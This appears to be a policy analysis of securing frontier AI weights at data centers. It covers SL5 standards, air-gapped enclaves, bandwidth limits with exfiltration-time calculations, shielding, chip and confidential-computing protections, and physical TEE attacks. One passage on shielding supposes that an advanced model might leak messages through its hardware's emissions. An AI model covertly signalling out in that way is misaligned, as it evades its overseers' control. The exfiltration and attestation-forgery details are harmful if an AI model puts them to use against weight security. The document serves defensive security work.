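On paper, the government expansion equals about four sites the size of Colossus 1. But Amazon has not published how it will divide the capacity. There are two regions at each of the three levels. An even split would give each region

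1,300 MW ÷ 6 ≈ 217 MW,

which is less than Colossus 1 alone. Amazon could of course concentrate the new machines in one place. If it did so in a Top Secret region, the result would be large enough for serious training runs, though still well short of what Anthropic is buying.

If construction takes 18 to 24 months, data centers begun in 2026 would open between mid-2027 and the end of 2028. Rooms for classified work may take longer because they have to meet ICD 705, the intelligence community's construction rules. The new capacity could therefore arrive around the time the SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5, but Amazon intends it for government customers. The uses Amazon mentions include training and customizing models and accessing finished ones such as Claude.

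### Keeping up with new hardware

AI developers replace chips and software quickly, which is harder to do in a classified environment. When Amazon's Secret Region opened, it offered only some of the services in the commercial cloud. The following year, AWS announced 11 more accredited services. Government customers could accept the delay because they were mostly replacing much older systems, but an AI developer racing competitors might not accept it.

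When Los Alamos moved Venado, a supercomputer it already owned, to its secure network, the move cut off a number of scientific projects. That is a big reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work. Its supercomputers used to last five to six years on average and now last three to five. At that rate, a classified building used for 15 years would go through three to five generations of machines, and someone would have to vet each generation before it went in.

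Security rules can also make the people who work under them less productive. A US official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, such as the ability to build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves). GenAI.mil is unclassified, so an air gap doesn't explain the difference. Still, a developer that moved its researchers into a restricted environment would have to rebuild many of their everyday tools there, and there is no public case of a frontier developer doing its main research this way.

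### A European sovereign cloud

DISA requires data to stay under exclusive US jurisdiction partly to protect it from seizure by foreign governments. European customers worry about seizure by the US government, because most large cloud companies are American. A sovereign cloud is meant to put a region under the control of a chosen country's law, staff and owners.

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026 and separated it from the rest of its business. German companies managed by EU citizens operate it. EU residents handle daily operations, support and access to the buildings, and Amazon has said it will gradually move to using only EU citizens for these jobs. The cloud has its own identity and billing systems. Amazon also says the cloud could keep running if disconnected from the rest of AWS, because authorized staff in Europe have access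 to a copy of the source code.

The weak point is that Amazon still owns the German companies. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if the data is abroad. A US court could therefore order the American parent to obtain data from its subsidiary. The German managers might refuse, because EU data protection law does not recognize a foreign court's order for personal data unless an international agreement supports it. Either the parent would then breach US law or the subsidiary would breach EU law.

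Amazon's answer is partly that staff who cannot read a customer's data have nothing useful to hand over. This works well for stored files that the customer has encrypted with its own keys. It is less certain for a model in use, because the weights have to be readable somewhere in the machine. Microsoft faces the same law. In June 2025, a senior legal officer of its French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent, though he added that this had not happened. A US order can therefore probably still reach a sovereign cloud that an American company owns, although the process would be slower and harder to keep quiet. A provider with no American owner or operations would be much harder to reach.

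A European sovereign cloud gives an American developer little protection from US authorities, who can serve an order on the developer itself wherever it keeps the weights. Placing a copy in Germany also brings the weights within reach of German authorities. The developer does gain a smaller and better-defined group of administrators. A European developer has more reason to care about who owns the host.

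### Trusting the host

Amazon's record since 2014 is good evidence that a commercial host can run isolated regions with vetted staff for years. No public report describes a foreign service stealing data from them, though agencies would have strong reasons to keep such a theft secret.

These clouds were not designed to keep the host out. DISA warns that shared clouds can give the provider's privileged users access to customers' systems and data, and its remedies are mostly screening, separation and monitoring. The agencies trust Amazon, and they have unusual means of keeping it trustworthy, including refusing or withdrawing clearances and threatening prosecution for mishandling secrets. Anthropic has none of these powers, and while the agencies don't compete with Amazon, several of Anthropic's hosts sell rival models.

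DISA distinguishes an ordinary cloud service, where the host dictates the technology and procedures, from a managed service, where the customer dictates them. The Pentagon can contract for a copy of a company's commercial cloud on Pentagon premises and have it run as a managed service. A developer that owned the land and controlled entry could ask for a similar arrangement, with the host's engineers entering as supervised visitors. It would need to agree on these terms before the host built the site, as the CIA did when it supplied the land for Amazon's data centers.

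## What must be decided before a data center is built

To set terms before its host builds, a developer must know early what to ask for. The most detailed public list of requirements for protecting weights against the most capable states is the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026.

The draft concentrates on slow measures such as construction, hardware purchases and staff vetting, so it leaves many of the other requirements for SL5 to later versions. Lower security levels are much easier to add to a working data center. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organized crime and insiders, which RAND considers feasible to introduce in stages within six to 12 months.

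The draft's acknowledgments include security staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Fluidstack, which is building Anthropic's sites in Texas and New York. Contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole draft, but people at all three companies know what an SL5 building would require. It is not public whether any of the companies has written these requirements into a contract.

### The attacker and the deadline

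If the SL5 attacker's 1,000 experts worked for three years, the budget of up to $1 billion would come to about $330,000 per person per year. The attacker also has a state's infrastructure and access that its agencies have built up over decades, neither of which money can buy quickly.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research. They expect it to earn more and more from using its best model internally and less from selling access, so it could afford to keep that model off the internet. Most of the design depends on this assumption, which doesn't fit a model that millions of customers use every day.

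The Task Force aims to make SL5 possible in 2028 or 2029, with six months for activation. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, puts activation at three to six months. It also says that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive too late, after AI has begun to automate AI research. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so even a developer that met the target might have little time to spare.

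Six months may be enough to move weights, disconnect networks, install approved software and tighten access rules, but it is too short to put up a shielded building or design a chip. Activating SL5 is therefore an option only at a site where this slower work is already done.

### Working inside an SL5 network

An SL5 network is air-gapped, but it can include several buildings and even offices in other cities. Inside it are one or more weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Work would go roughly as follows:

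1. Training data, code and other material from outside arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for content meant to poison or manipulate a model, and people review what the software flags.
2. Material that passes enters the SL5 network, where researchers plan their work and run ordinary programs.
3. A researcher who wants to run code directly on the weights submits it for testing. Once it has a cryptographic signature, it can enter the enclave. Nobody may write code interactively inside.
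4. The model trains or runs in the enclave, and its answers leave through a link whose speed the hardware limits.
5. If the model designs experiments of its own, they run outside the enclave on confined machines with few privileges.

Under this arrangement, researchers can test new code quickly as long as it doesn't touch the weights, but an office in San Francisco would have to meet the same building standard as the data center if its staff had access to the SL5 network. Traffic between buildings would pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product wouldn't expose the traffic.

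Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly over a network. It has to use encrypted drives to move any data too large to send within the speed limit.

The single-facility rule makes the choice of land and power a security decision. A developer that rents 300 MW in one state and 460 MW in another can't simply combine them to train one protected model. If its largest planned training run will need 1 GW, it has to find 1 GW in one place. The three to seven years that Brancucci and colleagues give for a grid connection then apply to the full 1 GW.

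### How long a leak would take

The speed limit is meant to work even if every other defense fails. A model's weights are far larger than most of its answers, so a slow link can carry the answers but would take impractically long to send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to calculate the limit from the model's size and the expected attacker, and don't set a figure themselves.

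The size of the leading closed models is not public, but Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* gives 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, for Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026. Developers increasingly store each weight in 8 bits, which is one byte. A model of that size would then take up 2.8 terabytes, or 2,800 gigabytes (GB). Rinberg, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, uses 100 GB a day as an example of a limit. At that rate, the theft would take

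2,800 GB ÷ 100 GB per day = 28 days.

Compression could make the theft much faster. Brown and his co-authors (2026) found that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, because a thief can accept slow, difficult decompression that would be useless in a commercial product. The table applies their range to the same model, assuming that the attacker uses the link's full capacity every day without being noticed.

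| Limit on outgoing data | No compression | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB a day | 28 days | 1.75 days | About 7 hours |
| 1 GB a day | 7.7 years | 175 days | 28 days |
| 0.1 GB a day | 77 years | 4.8 years | 280 days |

A limit of 100 GB a day would thus be far too generous against an attacker who is prepared to work for years. To make the theft take five years even with the strongest compression, the developer would have to set the limit at

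2,800 GB ÷ (100 × 1,826 days) ≈ 0.015 GB, or 15 megabytes, a day.

At six bytes per word, this is about 2.5 million words of plain text. A few hundred researchers could manage with that, but ten thousand AI agents could send out only 250 words each, which is tight for a research program. A developer might accept a shorter period, since a stolen model loses value as better ones appear.

Rinberg points out that a developer can't set the limit on outgoing data below the amount it has to send to customers, so compressing that text allows a lower limit. The draft suggests leaving out the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results before sending them, or sending only the plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave can carry out.

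Real attackers would probably take longer than the table shows, because they would have to share the link with legitimate traffic and hide the weights in that traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's answers for this kind of theft, with the aim of making it take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

The limit does not protect weights that a developer regularly sends between enclaves on encrypted drives. An attacker can target the courier, the keys or the people who load the data. A developer with a single site would avoid most of these trips.

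The limit on outbound data can be set once the model exists, but the building must be designed so that the limit can be enforced. Every cable that carries data out of the enclave must pass through the limiting hardware, which is much easier to guarantee if the architect has planned a single exit for those cables.

### The building

Thiergart and colleagues base their draft building requirements on ICD 705, the intelligence community's construction rules for classified work. Under the draft, any system that can reach the weights over the network must be in a "Red Zone". Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound, and it has no windows unless a safety code requires them. Air ducts, power cables and fire-suppression pipes must pass through the barrier without weakening it. This takes more work in an AI data center than in an office because the machines need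 so much power and cooling.

People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Motion detectors cover the inside. Under ICD 705, guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, and within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Weights in the memory of running machines presumably count as in the open. At a remote site, a five-minute response is realistic only if the guards are based there, so the plan has to include space for them.

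The draft also requires TEMPEST protection, which follows US standards for stopping equipment from leaking information through radio signals, power lines or other emissions. The room needs radio shielding and its own power conditioning, and all equipment must be wired. Thiergart and colleagues want these protections built in from the start as far as practical.

Machines that process the weights would also sit in shielded racks. The specification calls for 100 decibels of attenuation across most radio frequencies, which cuts a signal's power to one ten-billionth. Radio power in open space falls with the square of the distance, so this is roughly like moving a listener from 1 meter away to 100 kilometers away. The shielding is this strong partly because a sufficiently advanced model might learn to send messages through the emissions of the machine it runs on.

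Only people with the highest of the draft's five levels of vetting could enter a Red Zone alone in the sense of needing no escort, and even then at least two of them would have to be present. A single two-person post that is staffed around the clock takes

2 people × 168 hours = 336 working hours a week,

or more than eight full-time employees before holidays and illness. The total would be much higher in practice. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians go in often. A chipmaker's technician without the highest vetting would need an escort from someone who has it.

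The Pentagon's digital escorts had the right clearance but often couldn't judge the work they were supervising. The draft specifies the escort's vetting level and requires a log of the visit, but its access rules include nothing about technical skill. A developer would be wise to add a skill requirement to the contract.

### The US embassy in Moscow

The United States lost the use of an almost finished embassy office building in Moscow because it had too little control over construction, which began in 1979. Soviet workers put up the frame and cast many of the concrete parts off-site, where Americans couldn't watch.

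In 1985 the US government stopped construction of its new embassy in Moscow after inspectors found listening equipment in the structure. Soviet intelligence had built so much into the concrete and steel that the Americans couldn't be sure of removing it all. The building stood unfinished for years while officials and members of Congress argued about whether to demolish it.

The government eventually replaced the top two floors with four secure ones, using American workers with security clearances and materials shipped from the United States. The rebuilding cost about $240 million, and the building opened in 2000, 15 years after the work stopped and 21 years after it began. Staff could use the lower floors for less sensitive work, much as a developer could keep its ordinary models at a site it no longer trusted with its best one.

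The comparison is imperfect because the embassy was in the capital of the country that wanted to spy on it, and the bugs only had to pick up conversations and typing. A device hidden in the wall of a data center could capture a key or a password, but it would have difficulty sending out terabytes of data. In both buildings, though, guards, cameras and vetted staff arrive after the concrete has set and can't determine what is inside it.

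Equipment is the more likely route for compromising an AI data center. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that a project using today's supply chain could bring Chinese backdoors into its data centers, and that moving production to the United States would take years. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a prediction that China would delay deliveries of generators, transformers and other parts if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. A developer that wants trusted power equipment may therefore have to order it before finishing the building plans.

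The draft asks companies to inspect important components by X-ray, chemical analysis and electrical tests. It also asks them to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling works well for a flaw in every chip and badly for a few altered ones. Suppose that an attacker had altered 22 of the 220,000 chips in a site the size of Colossus 1. A random check of 1,000 would find at least one of them with a probability of only

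1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10 percent.

### Chips

An SL5 chip would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the server around it or opened the machine. The draft lists several features that it needs:

- a built-in identity and a secure store for keys
- control over its own memory, so that the server can't read the weights
- encryption of everything it sends to other chips
- protection against tampering wherever it handles unencrypted data
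- a check that only signed programs run

Current chips have some of these protections. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes encrypted links among up to eight chips, but a large training run connects thousands. The paper reports up to 98 percent of normal performance, based on NVIDIA's own measurements. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for some protections, and that manufacturers don't claim to stop physical attacks.

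The chip manufacturer has to add the missing features before a design goes to the factory, so a developer that is small or rents whatever chips its host has may have little influence over those features.

The draft offers one option that doesn't depend on the manufacturer. A developer could combine the many small operations of a model into a few large programs and verify that none of them can leak the weights, alone or in combination. This would make the software harder to write, and it is unclear whether it would work for all of a developer's training and research. *AI Security Priorities* goes further and proposes a "secure weight module", a separate device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case. It presents the module as something to develop, so a developer designing a building in 2026 can't count on it.

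Chips are still easier to change than a building, as long as the racks, power supply and cooling can take newer ones.

### What can wait

A developer can still reach SL5 later without building a complete SL5 site now. The table groups the requirements by when someone has to deal with them. Thiergart and colleagues don't rank them this way or give prices, so the grouping is an inference from how each measure works.

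| | Settle before the design | Leave room for now | Add at activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Country and state; enough power in one facility for the largest protected training run | Land for fences, a guard post and another building | Patrols and alarm procedures |
| Network | Which systems belong in the enclave | One exit for outgoing cables; hardened conduits between buildings; space for a staging area | The speed limit, encryption devices and list of approved programs |
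| Building | Who may build it; which ICD 705 rules apply | Walls and floors that can take shielding; space for vestibules and shielded racks; a separate power feed | Card readers and sensors |
| Chips | Security features, agreed with the manufacturer | Racks and cooling that can take later models | Keys, and tests of the features |
| Staff | Whether government help with vetting is necessary | Offices that could become Red Zones | Individual access and two-person approvals |

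A modest expense could save the most on the items in the middle column. An empty conduit or a stronger floor costs little during construction, but adding one later can mean shutting down machines and cutting into a finished wall. If preparing a site costs A and converting an unprepared one costs B, preparation pays for itself when the chance of needing SL5 there is greater than A ÷ B. If, to invent figures, A is $20 million and B is $200 million, the threshold is 10 percent. Accounting for the delay during conversion would lower the threshold further, because the developer would have to keep its model elsewhere or stop using it.

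Staff vetting is the hardest item to place in the table because the developer can approve individuals late but may need years to set up a vetting program or obtain the government's help. Location also matters. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and Illinois both have strict privacy laws, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how far employers there can monitor their staff.

### RAND's narrower design

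RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 data center that would only run finished models (inference), not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so weights can't leave through the line that brings questions in. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

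RAND says that organizations can build such a site today with proven technology, although in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. Both can be true because the new design limits connections, keeps the software fixed and lets few people in, which gives up much of what makes an ordinary AI data center useful. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also says that detailed design and prototyping still have to begin, so "today" refers to the technology, and nobody can order such a building yet.

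In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a short slide presentation from March 2026, Comer and Young (2026) started with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps that a data center has to carry out, and removed every step and feature that wasn't necessary. The resulting site has no networking, runs fixed software on custom equipment, and accepts delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside". If they are right, many existing sites are poor candidates for SL5, however much their owners spend. However, the slides don't include the reasoning behind that conclusion.

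NIST's draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers the widest range of facilities because it applies to AI data centers in general, including those with many customers. But it covers the least of each facility, only the computing environment, and leaves the site, building, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to separate work.

| | SL5 draft | RAND's inference site | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
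| Purpose | Train and use a model internally | Run a finished model for a few important uses | Secure AI data centers generally |
| Connections | Air gap, with a speed limit at the enclave | Few connections, with one-way devices | Monitored gateways; speed limits at some high-security sites |
| Software | Signed code in the enclave, more freedom outside | Fixed | Changes often, with human approval for critical steps |
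| Building and staff | ICD 705, TEMPEST, two-person access | Purpose-built, with restricted entry | Outside its scope |
| Several sites | Allowed, but each enclave stays in one | Not covered in RAND's summary | Allowed, with a warning about the links |

Guo and Tomlinson agree with the Task Force that security should be part of a data center from the beginning, which they say lowers the cost of fixing problems later. But a company that follows only NIST's draft could finish a building that can never reach SL5, because the draft doesn't cover walls. NIST took comments until September 25, 2026. The draft is voluntary, though Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) says parts of the final version could enter government purchasing rules and private contracts, as parts of earlier NIST documents did. FAI found that commonly used security standards were not designed for AI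 training, so contracts that refer to them have the same gap.

### Cost

Nobody has published a price for an SL5 data center, but the shielded racks alone suggest that it would be expensive. If 64 chips fit in a rack, a site with as many chips as Colossus 1 would need more than 3,400 shielded racks, each with openings for power and cooling that mustn't let radio signals out. Much of the cost could depend on whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels of shielding or a weaker specification would do, which Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided.

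Most models may never need such protection, and shielding every building would leave a company less money for everything else, including other security work. These are good reasons not to apply the standard everywhere. They are weaker reasons not to prepare one site, which may be all a developer needs if it keeps its most dangerous model there. That site has to be big enough to train the model as well as run it, or the weights will be exposed during training. The building that comes closest to "available today" is RAND's, which is for inference only.

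Builders also risk preparing for the wrong standard. It is still undecided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how far separate Red Zones can share power, cooling and fire suppression, all of which affects the floor plan. A builder who can't wait for the answer could choose a separate building with its own utilities, which would satisfy any of the possible rules but cost the most.

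### Slower research

Researchers at AI companies are used to changing code and seeing the result within minutes. Under the draft, they couldn't do this when working with a protected model's weights, because all code would first have to be tested and signed. Offices in Red Zones would have no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls. Every dataset from outside would be screened.

The draft proposes applying the strictest rules only inside the enclave and allowing quick experiments elsewhere in the SL5 network. That would help with work on smaller models and early-stage work on new training methods. It would help less with interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings and needs direct access to the weights. The rules would therefore slow some safety researchers the most.

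Screening is also unproven. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available methods can't reliably detect content that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model. They still require screening and hope for a research breakthrough. Until one comes, researchers would face the delay without getting full protection.

A developer that accepts these costs could fall behind one that doesn't. The Task Force therefore describes an option in which a company prepares the site, works normally, and activates SL5 only when its models become dangerous enough. This preparation leaves the competitive pressure in place and postpones the decision to a time when the model is more valuable and the company would lose more by slowing down.

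### Training across several sites

AI companies are moving toward training one model in several data centers at once, because few places have enough power for the largest runs. Microsoft, for example, links distant sites with dedicated fiber-optic cable so that they can train a model together almost in real time, according to Guo and Tomlinson, who warn that attackers can target these links. The draft's single-facility rule would largely prevent companies from training protected models this way.

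Sites that train a model together exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 2.8 trillion weights and updates of two bytes per weight, one full exchange is 5.6 terabytes, which would take more than 15 years to send over a network limited to 1 GB a day. A courier with encrypted drives could deliver it in a day, and Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by drive as a speculative possibility for one kind of training. But if an ordinary run exchanged updates every ten seconds, it would make 8,640 exchanges a day, so researchers would have to find training methods that work with far fewer.

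The rule might be stricter than necessary. The Task Force is asking experts whether several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance link from attack by a state. If they could, developers might be able to train across sites, and finding a single site with enough power would matter less. A developer choosing land in 2026 doesn't have that answer, so the cautious choice is one large site, even though that is the hardest kind to find.

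*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that keeping a model's weights in a small number of data centers could also let other governments monitor how a country uses the model. Those governments would have to trust that nobody could move the weights elsewhere, even with an insider's help.

### Who certifies the site

Under ICD 705, a government official decides whether a room is secure enough. The draft gives this job to the developer's own chief security officer or the site's security manager. Thiergart and colleagues question whether such self-certification means much. The Pentagon's experience with Microsoft gives reason for doubt. Microsoft, as the host, paid the assessor, and officials learned about the digital escorts from the press.

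Private companies also can't run full clearance investigations, as governments can, so they have to rely on a questionnaire, interviews and records they can lawfully obtain. They can't normally buy the encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for classified traffic, or use the government's program for trusted chip factories. Thiergart and colleagues say developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws to get adequate vetting.

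A developer that expects to need this help has a reason to involve the government before it designs the building. Officials could then inspect the plans and the construction work, which they can't do afterwards. The developer would give up some control over its site and might have to accept the government as a customer. If it waits, it risks finishing a building that meets the draft's written requirements but that no agency will accredit.

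## Protecting weights from the operator of a shared cloud

OpenAI and Anthropic serve their models largely from rented data centers, where the host's staff maintain the machines. If cryptography and trusted chips could keep the weights secret from the staff, it would matter much less who controlled the building. Confidential computing protects weights fairly well against administrators who work through the host's software, but poorly against someone who can open the server.

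Encryption alone isn't enough, because a chip has to combine a user's input with the actual weights to produce an answer. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are too immature for AI's scale and speed, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere in the machine. Confidential computing confines them to a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area whose memory even the operating system can't read and where debugging tools don't work.

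### How the weights reach the chip

Pattern Labs and Anthropic worked out how a developer could run a finished model in a TEE on a host's machines. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how two recent generations of NVIDIA's AI chips fit into such a system. Put together, the process is roughly this:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker burns a secret key into each chip. This key is the basis of the hardware root of trust, the part of the system on which every later check depends.
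2. The developer encrypts the finished weights and puts them in the host's storage. A key server holds the key that decrypts them.
3. The host starts a TEE on one of its machines and runs a loader program in it. The loader contains no secrets, so the host may read its code.
4. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software that is running and signs it. This signed report is called an attestation. It includes a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the TEE.
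5. The key server checks that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint matches a program the developer has approved. It then encrypts the weights' key with the TEE's public key and sends it over. Others may intercept the message, but only this TEE can open it.
6. The TEE decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the AI chip, which decrypts them in its own memory and runs the model.
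7. If the model needs several AI chips, they exchange data over encrypted links.

If someone at the host secretly adds code to the loader, the fingerprint changes and the key server does not release the key. The developer also has to know that the approved fingerprint belongs to harmless code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the host and the developer each read the source code and build the loader separately. If the two builds are identical, neither company has added anything that isn't in the source.

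### What the developer can stop trusting

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, network and storage. The encrypted weights can therefore be kept in ordinary cloud storage, where an administrator could copy but not use them. Cohere's *Security Model* explains, for the company's encrypted AI service, that without such protection whoever supplies the machines can read anything in their memory.

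A TEE would also limit the damage from an arrangement like Microsoft's digital escorts. An engineer who got an escort to paste in a harmful command could still shut down a machine or delete files, but couldn't read what was inside a working TEE.

The key server then becomes an obvious target, so it matters who runs it. The host's own key service is the most convenient, but the host can get into it physically or over the network. An outsider who took over the developer's administrator account could also get the weights by editing one access rule. A developer can avoid both problems by running the server itself, but it then has to secure the server, connect it over an outside network and verify attestations correctly, all of which are difficult.

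For SL4 and SL5, RAND's 2024 study called for the TEE to generate a key itself and never release it. Some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key would exist only in memory. A power failure could erase it and make the encrypted weights unreadable unless the developer had kept another copy of the key or the weights, which it would also have to protect.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a model has to be loaded. This would also help a developer that wanted to leave a host, because the developer could make the host's encrypted copies useless by refusing to release the key again. Machines that had already loaded the weights would still keep them until someone shut the machines down, and a host or thief might store the encrypted copies in the hope of getting the key later.

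### What it still needs from others

The host still has to keep intruders away from the machines, install security updates and keep the service running. Unless it agrees otherwise, it also keeps the administrative tools to stop, copy or reconfigure the developer's systems. A contract can narrow these powers. Amazon, for example, guarantees in its service terms that no operator can access customers' data on the Nitro System.

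The chipmaker has to keep its signing keys secret, write firmware without serious flaws and deliver chips that nobody has altered. Anyone who stole the right signing key could forge attestations. When a developer rents Amazon's servers, Amazon is both the host and the maker of the trusted hardware. Its Nitro system may well stop a dishonest technician, but it offers less protection if Amazon itself, or a government that can give it orders, wants the weights. A server with an AMD processor and NVIDIA chips divides this trust among more companies, though a serious flaw at any one of them may be enough to expose the weights.

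The developer also has to withdraw its approval of an old loader when it discovers a flaw in it. Otherwise, an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn against using one key for too many copies of a model, because a single theft would then expose them all.

All of this applies only to running a finished model. During ordinary training the weights exist in readable form, and one forgotten readable backup would defeat the whole system. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the readable copies as soon as training ends or training inside a TEE, but they don't provide a design for the second option. Confidential inference could therefore help most at the many sites that serve customers, but the training site would still need a different solution.

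It isn't publicly known how much of this design protects Claude today. When the paper came out, Anthropic said it was "researching and building" the technology and gave weight security as one of two reasons for adopting it. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts, with about 70 percent confidence, that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027.

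### NVIDIA's chips

NVIDIA introduced these protections with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and improved them in Blackwell. The chips run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and they encrypt everything they exchange with the main processor. They also disable debugging and remote-management features that could expose a customer's data. In NVIDIA's own tests of Blackwell with the Qwen 3.5 model, the protections slowed the model only slightly.

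The AI chip can't provide this protection alone. It needs an Intel or AMD main processor with its own TEE, which handles the weights first and configures the AI chip. Thiergart and colleagues identified this dependence as a gap in Blackwell. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the main processor from the trusted part of the system. So the dependence is avoidable in principle, but a developer renting NVIDIA machines has to accept it.

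*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100, explains that an attacker who breaks into the main processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) also undermines the AI chip's protection. Flaws in main processors are common enough for this to matter. The paper cites 12 others, published since 2022, on flaws in AMD's or Intel's TEEs. The manufacturers deal with such flaws through updates, which a host has to install promptly.

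Encrypted links between AI chips are more recent. When eight Hopper chips work together in NVIDIA's protected mode, the traffic between them is unencrypted. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted links among up to eight Blackwell chips, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month listed only a single-chip mode for its Blackwell B200 (NVIDIA, 2025).

Eight chips may also be too few. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 GB of memory each, so a model with 2,800 GB of weights, the example from the previous section, needs at least

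2,800 GB ÷ 80 GB = 35 chips.

A group of eight GPUs would hold less than a quarter of the model, so the developer would have to divide it among several groups and protect the traffic between them with its own software. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises protection for a whole rack with the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system. If this works as advertised, developers could avoid that extra work for many models, but only at sites that have the new machines.

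Outsiders can't easily check any of these claims. Most of the software and firmware behind NVIDIA's protections is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to work out how the protections function from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. IAPS thinks current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its radio signals or power use. It says independent researchers find these weaknesses hard to study, partly because of the same secrecy.

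### Google's and Amazon's chips

Less is clear about the AI chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, which matters particularly to Anthropic because the two companies are among its largest hosts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name Google's Confidential Space and Amazon's Nitro System as examples of confidential computing, but their descriptions concern work on ordinary processors. Their only example of an AI chip with built-in protection is the H100.

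As a fallback for AI chips without such protection, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching the chip to a TEE on the main processor. They warn that this approach, in which the weights travel unencrypted between the processor and the chip, is "not airtight". Google's and Amazon's own chips may have stronger protections, but a developer should ask for evidence for each type of chip before signing a contract.

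### Physical attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from the latest Intel and AMD TEEs. It requires physical access to the server and, according to SecurityWeek, equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers also broke NVIDIA's AI-chip attestation, which relies on the main processor. Two other recently disclosed attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

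The loss of attestation keys is especially serious because, in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the key server uses attestation to decide whether to release the key to the weights. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. A developer in another city would have no obvious way to tell the difference, because attestation doesn't show where a machine is or who has physical access to it.

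AMD and Intel don't plan to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack succeeded but classifies physical attacks as outside the scope of AMD's protection. SC Media reports that Intel takes the same position.

NVIDIA's threat model, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. It includes "basic" ones, such as devices that tap the connections to a server's memory. Thiergart and colleagues' statement that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks is therefore too broad in NVIDIA's case. AMD, however, puts attacks on those same connections out of scope. A developer that rents NVIDIA chips in a server with an AMD processor can't count on the protection that NVIDIA lists among its goals, because part of it depends on AMD.

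Opening the AI chip itself is much harder, and Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who tried would run a high risk of destroying it. That risk would probably deter a technician acting alone, but an attacker with the SL5 budget of up to $1 billion could afford to ruin many chips.

The chipmakers have a reasonable case, because their parts usually go into servers in guarded buildings and the industry's stated aim for confidential computing is only to make attacks impractical or not worth the cost. That may be enough for a company's payroll records, but frontier weights are worth far more to a thief, and $1,000 is about a millionth of the SL5 attacker's budget.

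Undisturbed time with a suitable machine is harder for an attacker to get than the equipment. Guards, cameras and staff determine whether the attacker gets that time, so trusted chips can't yet replace control of the building. The chips do reduce the number of people the developer has to worry about, from everyone with an administrator's password to mainly those who can touch the servers or send someone to them.

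### The case for hyperscalers

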